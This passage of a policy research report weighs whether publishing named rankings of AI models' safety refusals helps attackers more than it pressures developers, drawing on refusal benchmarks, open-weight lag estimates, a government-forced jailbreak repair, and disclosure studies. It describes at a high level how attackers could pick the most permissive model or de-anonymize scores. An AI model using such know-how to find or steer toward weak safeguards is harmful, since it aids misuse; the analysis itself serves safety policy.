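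Marshall and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would gain by trying several models. The most permissive model alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, or 95.2%. Adding a second model raised the total to 384, and six models together answered 388. Adding more models did not increase the total. Someone who wanted any answer, correct or not, would therefore need to find only one permissive model. But the researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, and the most permissive models were mostly older, smaller or open-weight. Many of them may resemble the invented Model B, which answers most requests but is often wrong.

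Public sources also let people look for a model that is both capable and permissive. SecureBio has a second dashboard, which gives biology capability scores for more than three years of models from nine companies. Artificial Analysis plots refusal rates against general ability. Emmerson and colleagues let readers adjust how heavily capability counts in a model's grade. General ability is only a rough measure of dangerous knowledge, but these charts come closer to what an attacker needs than refusal rates alone.

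Some of these projects considered attackers when they designed their tests. Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models locally without separate filters, to simulate what a motivated attacker could do with each. It said the index was meant to help users and decision-makers choose models. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

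Developers publish comparisons too. Reflection ran BioTIER on its own Beam model and twelve others and reported that Beam came second, with a refusal rate of 64.6%. News sites also report such results to people who would not look for a technical report. Whitehead (2026) told general readers in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models had done worst.

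So much is already public that it is hard to argue another ranking would reveal a secret. But the existing comparisons sometimes disagree. One open-weight model refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. On *RefusalBench*, another public table of biology refusals, the same model was among nine that reliably refused clearly dangerous requests, and it also refused 91% of harmless ones. The two teams used different prompts and may have accessed the model through different services. An attacker who read only one of the tables would have thought the model promising or avoided it, depending on which table it was.

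The order of models can even change within one comparison. When Emmerson and colleagues counted only a model's worst response to each item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points and some models changed places. A new ranking could therefore help attackers if it is more reliable than the old ones or covers a field that nobody has tested, but another table of plain biology refusals would help them much less.

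### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The further open-weight models trail the best closed ones, the less useful they are to an attacker as a fallback. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, which is how much earlier a closed model reached the open-weight model's score.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, on average | About 3 months |
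| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |

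In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI collects its estimates of how far these models are behind the frontier. The UK institute (AISI) published its own estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka published his in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). SecureBio's BioTIER paper also gives a figure of around four months, but this is not independent evidence because it cites Epoch AI's estimate from May.

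Part of the variation comes from what the tests measure. AISI found that open-weight models lagged less on short tasks than on simulated attacks with many steps, although it considered the multi-step result weaker because it came from fewer tests. Open-weight models may be nearly as good at individual skills but worse at combining them over a long task.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly 4–6 months on public ones and 8–10 months on private ones. This may be because developers of open-weight models train more heavily on public questions or similar material, which would make the models look more capable than they are. If so, the shorter estimates overstate how well an open-weight model would do on an attacker's own task.

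The measured lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on the date of the calculation. When the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro released its files on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day and drops when a stronger open-weight model comes out. Epoch AI's average smooths out these movements.

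Raschka also calculated that the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. That gap matters to a company that can only use American models, but an attacker can download a model from anywhere, so the best open-weight model from any country matters more here. Developers may also have stronger unreleased closed models, but attackers ordinarily cannot use those.

### Whether open-weight models make the ranking irrelevant

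If an open-weight model is only a few months behind the best closed models and rarely refuses, it may not matter much which closed model has the weakest safeguards. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that one leading open-weight model refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks it was given. SecureBio concluded that even the strongest safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available.

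Price is unlikely to stop anyone from using public models. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with either of two closed models, about $46 with one open-weight model, and about $1.19 with another.

Still, a lag of several months leaves some room for a ranking to help malicious users. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have tools of similar strength. That assumes the closed models' safeguards hold. If one of these models has weak safeguards, a ranking makes it easier for attackers to find that model and get the new capability early.

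The preparation time for any one capability is short. AISI had warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match the large advances that two closed models had made in April 2026. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that an open-weight model with few safeguards had similar abilities. The US government's testing centre had also published its own assessment of that model. But each new generation of closed models opens another gap. A regularly updated ranking could therefore help attackers repeatedly, for a few months each time, as long as at least one leading closed model has weak safeguards.

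Attackers also take time to change tools. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on open-weight release, distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time a particular person needs to switch models. A well-organised group might switch in a day. Someone with little technical skill may never manage to run a large open-weight model, though commercial services can make this easier. Bengio and colleagues noted that websites can remove open-weight models, which is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users even though copies survive elsewhere. For these people, a familiar chatbot with weak safeguards may be the most practical option.

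The argument from open-weight models is therefore strongest for skilled attackers who do not need the very best model. It is weaker for unskilled people, who may depend on closed products, and for anyone who needs an ability that only the newest closed models have.

### What attackers cannot easily see for themselves

A model's general ability is easy to judge because companies advertise it and ordinary users discuss it. A weakness in its safeguards for one field is much harder to see. In FAR.AI's tests, for example, someone who saw only the biology results would have got the wrong impression of the other four fields.

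The developer's reputation is not a reliable guide either. In BioTIER, models from a single developer refused between 28.1% and 96.4% of the dangerous prompts. The stricter models were mostly larger and newer, but an outsider would have struggled to guess how wide the range was or exactly which models refused least.

Some weaknesses are so widespread that a ranking of models would hardly help an attacker. Marshall and colleagues found one narrow topic on which most of the 52 models answered every prompt. Prompts on this topic made up 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. The researchers named the models but withheld the topic for safety reasons. This was sensible, because when nearly every model answers prompts on a topic, knowing the topic helps an attacker more than knowing which model to use.

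Unlike reading a table, testing models directly can also expose the tester. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account over use linked to violent activity. Eight months later the person linked to the account killed eight people in Canada. GMA Network reported that OpenAI had not informed the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. Nothing in the report suggests that this person was comparing models, but the case shows that users who are noticed are not always stopped. People who test an open-weight model on their own computer avoid the risk of being noticed.

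A trusted table may help unskilled people most, because they can read a letter grade even if they lack a skilled attacker's ability to write good test requests, judge the answers and try a jailbreak if a model refuses. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore their index, 20 reported understanding what the scores represented, but only 10 reported understanding what the scores did not represent. The sample was small and the researchers did not test the volunteers' understanding, but the results suggest that readers find a simple score easier to grasp than its limits.

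The same misunderstanding could also make a ranking less useful to an unskilled attacker, who might choose the most permissive model without knowing that its answers are often wrong, and then fail to recognise the errors. Unskilled attackers save the most effort by using a ranking, but they are also the most likely to choose a model that doesn't help them. It is unknown which effect is larger, since no study has given non-experts a safety ranking and observed which model they chose.

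### How quickly rankings go out of date

Safeguards on closed models can change without any announcement. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading closed models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading:

| Position in May | Refusal rate in May | Refusal rate in July | Position in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 94.9% | 95.0% | Strictest |
| Second | 80.2% | 68.0% | Third |
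| Third | 67.2% | 52.3% | Most permissive |
| Most permissive | 45.5% | 73.5% | Second |

An attacker who used the May results in July would have chosen a model that now refused 73.5% of dangerous prompts. The average refusal rate across the four models was 72.2%, so the old ranking had become slightly less useful to the attacker than a random choice. With up-to-date results, the attacker could have chosen a model that refused only 52.3%.

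The large improvement seems to have come from a filter in the developer's service. In May the service itself blocked none of the dangerous prompts for that model, but by July it produced almost all of the refusals. Developers can add or adjust such a filter without retraining the model. LatchBio, a biology software company, saw a similar change in another closed model. The version available to users during LatchBio's latest test did significantly better than versions it had tested earlier.

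These examples support only a limited conclusion. The four models were all fairly strict compared with the rest of the 52, and even a shift of 28 percentage points would not reverse the order of a model that refuses 5.6% of requests and one that refuses 96.4%. Results for open-weight models stay valid longer because a developer cannot change copies people have already downloaded. They become less useful mainly when a more capable open-weight model comes out.

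Publishers can also update their rankings. Gray Swan dated two of its model reports 17 November 2026 and a third 18 November, and was still adding results in December. Customers and regulators need current information as much as attackers do. As a tracker becomes more reliable for them, changes in safeguards offer less protection against attackers who use it.

### One more ranking and a shared rule of restraint

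There is good reason to think that one more ranking adds little when other comparisons are already available. But if all publishers agreed to withhold models' names, the effect might not be small.

Suppose each ranking has an independent 20% chance of reaching a given attacker. If five are already public, the chance that the attacker has seen at least one is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A sixth raises it to 74%, so its publisher could correctly say that it added only about 7 percentage points. Each of the other five publishers could say the same about its own ranking. But if all six publishers had withheld their rankings, the chance would have been zero. In the earlier illustration, where an accurate ranking raised an attacker's chance of success by 18.5 points, the sixth ranking adds about 1.2 points and all six together add almost 14.

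The 20% is invented, and the example assumes that attackers cannot get the information elsewhere. They could test models themselves, ask on criminal forums or use an open-weight model. If half of them would have found the weakest model without a ranking, the benefit of the rule is half as large. Withholding names would also remove whatever pressure publicity puts on developers. The existence of six rankings does not show whether a shared rule would achieve a lot or very little.

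The rule would also be difficult to establish. Publishers of named comparisons include nonprofits, companies with products to sell, a broadcaster, academic researchers and AI developers commenting on their rivals. An agreement among a few safety organisations would not bind the others. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of a permissive open-weight model, but others could still test it, and BioTIER's list of 52 models includes many of the best-known open-weight ones.

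### The unilateralist's curse

There is a general reason to expect too much publication when each group decides alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described the "unilateralist's curse". They showed that when any one of several people can take a step that affects them all, and each acts on their own judgement, the step will happen more often than it should, even if everyone wants only the common good.

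This is because one decision to go ahead is enough, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about the consequences. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

Suppose that publishing a ranking would do more harm than good, and that ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With five groups the chance is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%.

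If ten groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. But groups that read the same research and consult the same experts will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always reached the same decision, the chance would be only 10%, however many groups there were. The true figure for ten groups probably lies between the two.

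Schubert (2022) lists several remedies, including discussion before anyone acts, a group decision procedure, and a norm of deferring to the others. Even a weak procedure can make a large difference. Requiring a group to get independent agreement from at least one of the other nine before publishing cuts the chance of a wrong publication from 65% to about 26%. Requiring six of the ten to agree cuts it to about 0.015%.

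But these procedures also block useful publications. Suppose the ranking would do more good than harm, but each of the ten groups has only a 10% chance of recognising this. Requiring a second group to agree cuts the chance that the ranking is published from 65% to 26%. A reply called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop somebody else from acting. The curse is a reason to consult other groups before publishing and to take their disagreement seriously. It cannot show that publishing a ranking is harmful, because the calculation behind the curse assumes that it is.

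If ten groups had considered publishing a ranking and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly doing so, six or more would publish only about once in 7,000 cases. On those assumptions, the unilateralist's curse could easily explain one or two rankings, but not the six that existed by December 2026. A better explanation would be that publishing is not such a clear mistake, or that the groups share a reason to publish anyway. Rankings attract attention, and some of the publishers sell testing or advice.

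The calculation also depends on how many groups decided not to publish. If sixty groups had considered publishing, we would expect six wrong decisions at a 10% error rate. Ackerman and colleagues explained in print why they withheld a name, but most groups that decide against publishing probably leave no public trace.

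## How naming weak models can reduce misuse

Naming a weak model may prompt its developer to repair the safeguards, customers to choose another product, or a regulator to step in. If they act soon enough, publication can prevent more misuse than it causes, even if some attackers also read the ranking.

### Who can act on a named result

Developers can act most directly because they control the safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argued that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers already had working defences. If so, developers of weak models mainly lack a reason to spend money on stronger safeguards. They pay for the safeguards and lose some customers when a filter blocks harmless requests, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. A bad public result makes weak safeguards more expensive for the developer.

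Developers also have commercial reasons to hide their models' weaknesses. The legal scholar Peter Swire distinguished these from security reasons in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A developer might keep a weakness secret because rivals would mention it to customers, even if the public would be safer knowing about it.

Buyers may care which models are named as weak because a company that builds a public chatbot on somebody else's model takes on part of the risk but cannot easily judge how well the model resists jailbreaks. Some buyers, however, prefer a model that refuses less. Attackers can also keep using a weak model after careful customers leave, so buyers' choices reduce misuse mainly if the lost income persuades the developer to improve it. FAR.AI suggested that governments, which are large buyers, could make its minimum standard a condition of public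 contracts.

Regulators have small testing budgets, and named results can help them decide which models and fields to examine first.

Named results also let outsiders check developers' claims about themselves. According to FAR.AI, developers had usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor. That comparison can show that a model has improved, but not whether it is secure or how it compares with its rivals. A pooled result cannot show either of those things.

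A publisher can send results to developers and regulators privately, so only buyers and the public strictly need publication. For developers, publication is more useful than a private warning only if public embarrassment makes them act sooner.

### When disclosure helps security in theory

Computer security experts often say there is "no security through obscurity", while a traditional military saying is that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to explain when each is right. He argued that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers who learn of a flaw can fix it. But an army gains little by publishing the location of its land mines, since outsiders have little to teach it.

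The model rates several factors as high or low, without numbers. One, described in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), is how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy works poorly when attackers can try repeatedly and learn each time, but it works well for an eavesdropper, whose target may learn nothing.

By this test, hiding the name of a model that rarely refuses plain requests gives little protection. Hiding how well models resist jailbreaks should give more protection, because attackers learn less from each attempt.

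Defenders also learn less from a ranking than programmers learn from a report of a flaw. A developer can already test its own model, and a score does not show how to improve it, so a ranking mainly gives the developer a motive to improve the model.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned against applying the lessons of computer security to AI research. They were responding to a debate that began in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from software security, saying that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

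Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments depend on how easily somebody can fix the problem. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and computers may install it automatically. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits instead. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. Recognising people by voice is useful, and no patch can stop people doing it.

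Tools that detect AI-generated material only partly help. The researchers who built Grover, which generates fake news articles, found that articles that got past their detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless they retrained it on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They set aside the other benefits of open science, so they were not arguing against publication overall.

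Their warning applies less strongly to a ranking of closed models. It was about research that gives attackers a new tool, while a ranking identifies a weakness in a product that one company controls. That company can protect against misuse by every user at once by adding a filter to its service, which is much closer to patching software.

Open-weight models are more like another of their examples, master-keyed locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. The developer of an open-weight model is in an even worse position than the locksmiths because it does not know where all the copies are.

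According to the paper, publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves. For a ranking of plain refusals, this zone includes people with very little skill, who only have to open a different chatbot. For a ranking of resistance to jailbreaks, it consists mostly of people who can use a jailbreak but lack the time or money to test many models.

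### How much extra misuse a faster repair can justify

Suppose a weakness would last 180 days if nobody published it, and the developer would repair it within 30 days of publication. More attackers would use it during those 30 days. If there is one case of misuse a day without publication, and publication multiplies the daily rate by *m*, the totals are:

Without publication: 180 × 1 = 180 cases

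With publication: 30 × *m* cases

Publication reduces total misuse only if 30 × *m* is less than 180, which means that *m* must be less than six. If the daily rate doubles, the total falls from 180 cases to 60. If it rises tenfold, the total grows to 300. The break-even point depends on how fast the repair is:

| Days from publication to repair | Increase in daily misuse at which publication breaks even |
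|---|---|
| 10 | 18 times |
| 30 | 6 times |
| 60 | 3 times |
| 90 | 2 times |
| 150 | 1.2 times |

Nobody has measured *m* for a ranking. In the earlier example with two weak models and two strong ones, an accurate ranking raised an attacker's chance of reaching a weak model from about 82% to 100%, a factor of 1.23. If those figures were right, publication would reduce misuse if both weak models were repaired within about 147 days instead of 180. But the example left out people who would never have tried any model without the publicity, so the true increase could be larger.

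The developer may also do nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it repairs the weakness in 30 days and a 50% chance that the weakness lasts the full 180 days. The average is then 105 days, and publication breaks even at an increase of 1.7 times (180 ÷ 105). If the chance of a fast repair is 20%, it breaks even at 1.2 times. A ranking that developers are likely to ignore is therefore hard to justify by its effect on repairs, unless it attracts very few attackers.

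Some misuse will also continue after a repair because the repair is incomplete or attackers move to another weak model. If half of the original misuse continues for the remaining 150 days, that adds 75 cases. Publication then reduces total misuse only if there are fewer than 105 cases in the first 30 days, so the break-even increase falls from 6 times to 3.5 times.

All these calculations treat every case as equally harmful. That is reasonable for fraud or routine hacking, where there are many small cases, but much less so for biological weapons, where one successful attack could do more harm than all the other cases combined. A patient expert may need only a few weeks with a weak model, so a fix after 30 days could come too late.

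Publishing a risk ranking does not fix the weakness in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Any increase in misuse of those copies is therefore a net loss, unless publication also makes later releases safer or the model harder to get.

Suppose publication increases misuse of existing copies of a model by 20%, and the developer's next model would otherwise attract as much misuse as the current one did before publication. The increase would be offset if publication also led the developer to cut misuse of the next model by 20%. Better refusals might not achieve this, because attackers can easily remove them or keep using the old model. The developer would probably have to leave dangerous material out of the training data or keep the next model closed. Websites could also stop offering the current model's files, and companies that run the model for customers could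 add filters, though these would mainly affect people who cannot run it themselves.

### Face-analysis companies after a public audit

The most direct evidence that publicly naming companies can lead them to change their products comes from face-analysis software. In the Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could tell whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the results privately in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018.

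*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the original audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
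| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women, the group with the most errors, fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so the audit very probably influenced those updates.

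The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for those two companies, so they could not tell whether the named companies had improved faster. The comparison also covered only five companies, and IBM's remaining gap was not much smaller than Kairos's.

The study also cannot separate the effect of publicity from that of the private warning. IBM released its update 66 days after the warning, while the other two companies took about 190 days. Buolamwini presented IBM's new results at the audit's public launch, so IBM must have done much of the work before the public knew about the problem, although it knew publication was coming. The most likely explanation is that a private warning works better when the developer expects publication to follow.

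Earlier audits had often hidden the companies' names or examined a single company. This audit named three companies at once to create competition, and the researchers hoped that an improvement by one would put pressure on the others. An AI ranking could create the same pressure, unlike a pooled result.

The follow-up also showed why outside checks are useful. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but the researchers measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Both figures could be correct, but a customer who saw only IBM's would have overestimated the software's accuracy.

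Kamala Harris, then a senator, also cited the audit in letters to federal agencies, and civil rights groups cited it when they asked companies to stop selling face recognition to the police. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market and Amazon paused sales to police forces. These decisions followed large protests against racism in policing, so the audit was at most one of several causes.

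Companies may fix only what an auditor measures. In 2019 a US government laboratory tested 189 algorithms, most of them on the related task of matching faces. It found that false matches could be 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. An AI developer could similarly block the jailbreaks in a published test but leave its model vulnerable to others.

Face analysis differs from AI misuse in two larger ways. The audit could not make crimes easier to commit, so publishing it carried almost no security risk. The repair also made the product better for paying customers, whereas stronger AI safeguards can make a product worse by blocking harmless requests, so developers may be slower to respond.

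### How disclosure affects software patches and attacks

Software flaws are a closer comparison in one respect, since attackers read the disclosures. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure raised the chance of a company releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Companies responded more slowly when the disclosure did not come from CERT, a well-known centre that coordinates reports of flaws, so the publisher's standing may matter as well as the publicity.

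This effect is smaller than the one in the 180-day example. If the chance of a repair is the same every day and the average wait is 180 days, multiplying the chance by 2.5 reduces the average wait to 72 days. Total misuse before the repair would then stay the same if publication multiplied daily misuse by 2.5, rather than by six.

The raw data do not show the effect clearly. Shape of Code (2016), a software engineering blog, plotted how long the flaws in the researchers' data stayed unpatched and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. A simple plot can mislead, because researchers may report the most serious flaws privately and companies may repair those first. The estimate therefore depends on how well the statistical model adjusts for these differences.

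Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attackers in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* They used records from 14 decoy computers that had no legitimate users, so attacks were easy to recognise. They counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen software flaws during nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks.

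The results varied with the method. When the researchers compared newly published flaws with still-secret ones, publication added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and a patch for a known flaw removed about 0.48. In a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, publication added only about 0.11 attacks, and a patch was associated with 0.17 more. Secret flaws attracted 0.55 attacks a day on average, so publication multiplied attacks by very roughly 2.3 on the first estimate and 1.2 on the second. A few heavily attacked flaws dominate these averages, so neither figure is reliable.

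Attackers learned from the patches themselves. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was available, but 40 days when there was none. Many users are slow to install patches, and attackers can exploit the delay. This problem is smaller for closed AI models, because the developer changes its own service and users don't have to install anything.

A later study, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013), found much larger increases. It used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anybody disclosed them. Before disclosure, the attacks lasted 312 days on average, and most reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the researchers recorded between 183 and 85,000 more malware variants each day, a rise they described as up to five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold.

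Even a repair within an hour would be too slow to make up for a 100,000-fold rise in misuse, but Bilge and Dumitras counted variants of malicious files, not successful attacks. Criminals can produce many variants of one program automatically, though Bilge and Dumitras doubted that this explained the whole increase. They had also selected flaws that attackers were already exploiting, so other criminals had working attack programs to copy.

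*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared fully disclosed security flaws with those disclosed in a more limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner and spread to more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks did not differ. The effect was stronger in periods when researchers reported many flaws at once, perhaps because security staff were too busy to deal with them all.

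Estimates of the increase in attacks therefore range from nothing to 100,000-fold, and none can be used directly as *m* for an AI ranking. A disclosure of a software flaw often contains enough detail for someone to write an attack program, which thousands of others can then copy. A ranking doesn't provide a program to copy, so the largest increases are unlikely to apply to it. Most of the attacks in these studies were also automated and took little effort, so they are weak evidence of how often somebody would attempt a rare and difficult crime.

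Naming weak models may also have smaller benefits than disclosing software flaws. When somebody discloses a software flaw, the people at risk can install a patch or stop using the program. The possible victims of a biological attack cannot protect themselves by reading a list of AI models, so they depend almost entirely on the developer or a government to act.

### Repairs by AI developers

AI developers repair safeguards when outsiders find weaknesses, but several documented repairs in 2025 and 2026 had little to do with published rankings. In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI said it had found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them. This is evidence that cooperation between testers and developers can improve safeguards, but not that public naming does.

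In the clearest case of a fast repair under pressure, the pressure came from a government. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred non-citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak with which the model could be used to search for software weaknesses. Anthropic could not separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new system to detect and block jailbreak attempts.

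The repair took 19 days from the government's order, faster than in the 180-day example. Anthropic could not sell the model in the meantime, and a low ranking would rarely create as strong an incentive. But the episode shows that a developer can improve safeguards within weeks when it has to.

Anthropic called for a shared framework for judging how serious jailbreaks are. It also said the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers no more help than they could get from other public models. Regulators with comparable results for several models could check a claim like that before deciding whether to restrict one of them.

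Other improvements are harder to explain. The weakest model in FAR.AI's tests no longer had its predecessor's weaknesses in biology when the leaderboard came out, so the leaderboard cannot have caused that improvement. BioTIER's repeat tests recorded one large improvement and two declines over a few weeks, but did not show why any of the developers made changes. In the July 2026 edition of *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), a monthly ranking by the security company F5, GPT-5.5's score rose from 65.35 to 78.47. OpenAI may have changed the model in response to its earlier score, but it may equally have had other reasons, or F5 may have changed its test.

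Public grades do not always push companies towards caution. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies by name, praised Anthropic for its transparency but urged it to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. The index grades company policy, however, and companies may face different pressures over policy than over a filter that engineers can improve in a few weeks.

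If a developer repaired its model soon after FAR.AI named it, it would be unclear whether the ranking prompted the repair, because Timm and colleagues had also privately sent the affected developers full transcripts of successful jailbreaks. The transcripts would help engineers find the problem, and the ranking would give their managers a reason to fund the work.

A publisher could test whether naming developers publicly makes them repair their models sooner than a private warning alone. It would warn all the developers privately, name a randomly chosen half of them at once, and name the rest some months later. If the first half repaired their models sooner, publicity would be the likely reason. With only a few leading developers, one round would provide little evidence, but a publisher that released results regularly could combine many rounds. It would need to retest with jailbreaks that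 the developers had not seen, or it might mistake a narrow patch for a real improvement.

The retests should also measure how hard each model is to break, not just whether somebody can break it. The UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks in every system it tested, so even a successful repair will usually make attacks take more time and effort rather than prevent them entirely.

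## How much detail to publish about each model

Publishers who think a full ranking would help attackers too much can release part of it. They can replace model names with letters, average the scores of several models, give each model one overall grade, or report only whether it passed a threshold. Each method also withholds information from customers, regulators or developers.

The invented scores below show the share of harmful requests that each of four models answers.

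| Model | Weapons | Fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| Birch | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Cedar | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Elm | 9% | 45% | 27% |

Cedar is by far the least safe model on weapons, though Elm is slightly worse on average. An attacker who wants help with a weapon would most want to know Cedar's name, and so would a customer who wants to avoid providing that help.

### Letters in place of names

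Suppose the publisher gives weapons scores for four models but labels them W, X, Y and Z instead of naming them. Readers learn that one of the four answers 40% of weapons requests, but not which one. An attacker who tries the models in random order will need to try 2.5 of them on average to reach that model, Cedar, compared with one if the publisher had named it. The attacker therefore still has to do some searching and run some risk of getting caught. But the attacker also knows from the scores that it is worth carrying on after a few refusals.

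Replacing model names with letters protects the model most useful to malicious users the least, because its extreme score is easy to recognise. Someone who sends 20 weapons requests to each model can expect about eight answers from Cedar and no more than about two from any of the others. If another tester has published fraud scores by name, and the anonymous table uses the same letters for fraud and weapons, a reader can also identify models by matching their fraud scores and then look up their weapons scores. The publisher can make identification harder by rounding the scores, shuffling the letters between fields or keeping the list of tested models secret.

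Replacing model names with letters hurts customers most, because they know that one of the four products is unsafe but can't tell which one to avoid. Birch's developer gets no credit for its good safeguards, and Cedar's developer shares the suspicion with three rivals. This largely removes the competitive pressure that seemed to work on face-analysis companies.

### Averages over several models

The pooled scores are 14% for weapons and 25% for fraud. A regulator can use these figures to see which field needs attention and whether the industry is improving. A customer can't use them to choose a product, and an attacker learns only that fraud requests succeed more often.

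An average can be a poor measure of danger, because attackers can choose the weakest model. If Ash, Birch and Elm all stopped answering weapons requests, the pooled score would fall from 14% to 10%, but anyone who found Cedar would still get 40% of their requests answered. A regulator would learn more about the problem from the range, which is 2% to 40%. Attackers would also learn from it that a weak model exists.

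Readers can sometimes work out a single model's score from a pooled average. If a publisher adds a fifth model and the average weapons score rises from 14% to 23%, the fifth model must have scored 59% (5 × 23 − 4 × 14), provided the first four scores have not changed. To prevent this, a publisher that regularly updates a pooled result would need to add several models at a time or avoid announcing which ones it had added.

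### One overall grade for each model

A publisher that ranked the models only by their average scores would put Elm last. A fraudster using that ranking would be right to try Elm first, but an attacker interested in weapons would also try Elm, which answers 9% of weapons requests, before Cedar, which answers 40%. A customer concerned about weapons might make the same mistake and choose Cedar as the safer of the two.

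An overall grade hides the most when a model is unusually weak in one field. If models that are strict in one field are usually strict in the others, readers can learn nearly as much from the grade as from detailed scores. FAR.AI's results for biology suggest that developers do not make their models stricter in every field at once.

Broad grades also hide differences in models' overall rates of unsafe responses. Maple and colleagues use five grades, from Poor to Excellent. A model earns Excellent if no more than 0.1% of its responses are unsafe, and the other grades depend on how its rate compares with a reference model's. If the reference model's rate is 10%, a model with a rate between 5% and 15% is graded Good. A model at 14% would then get the same grade as one at 6% but a different grade from one at 16%.

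### Passing or failing a threshold

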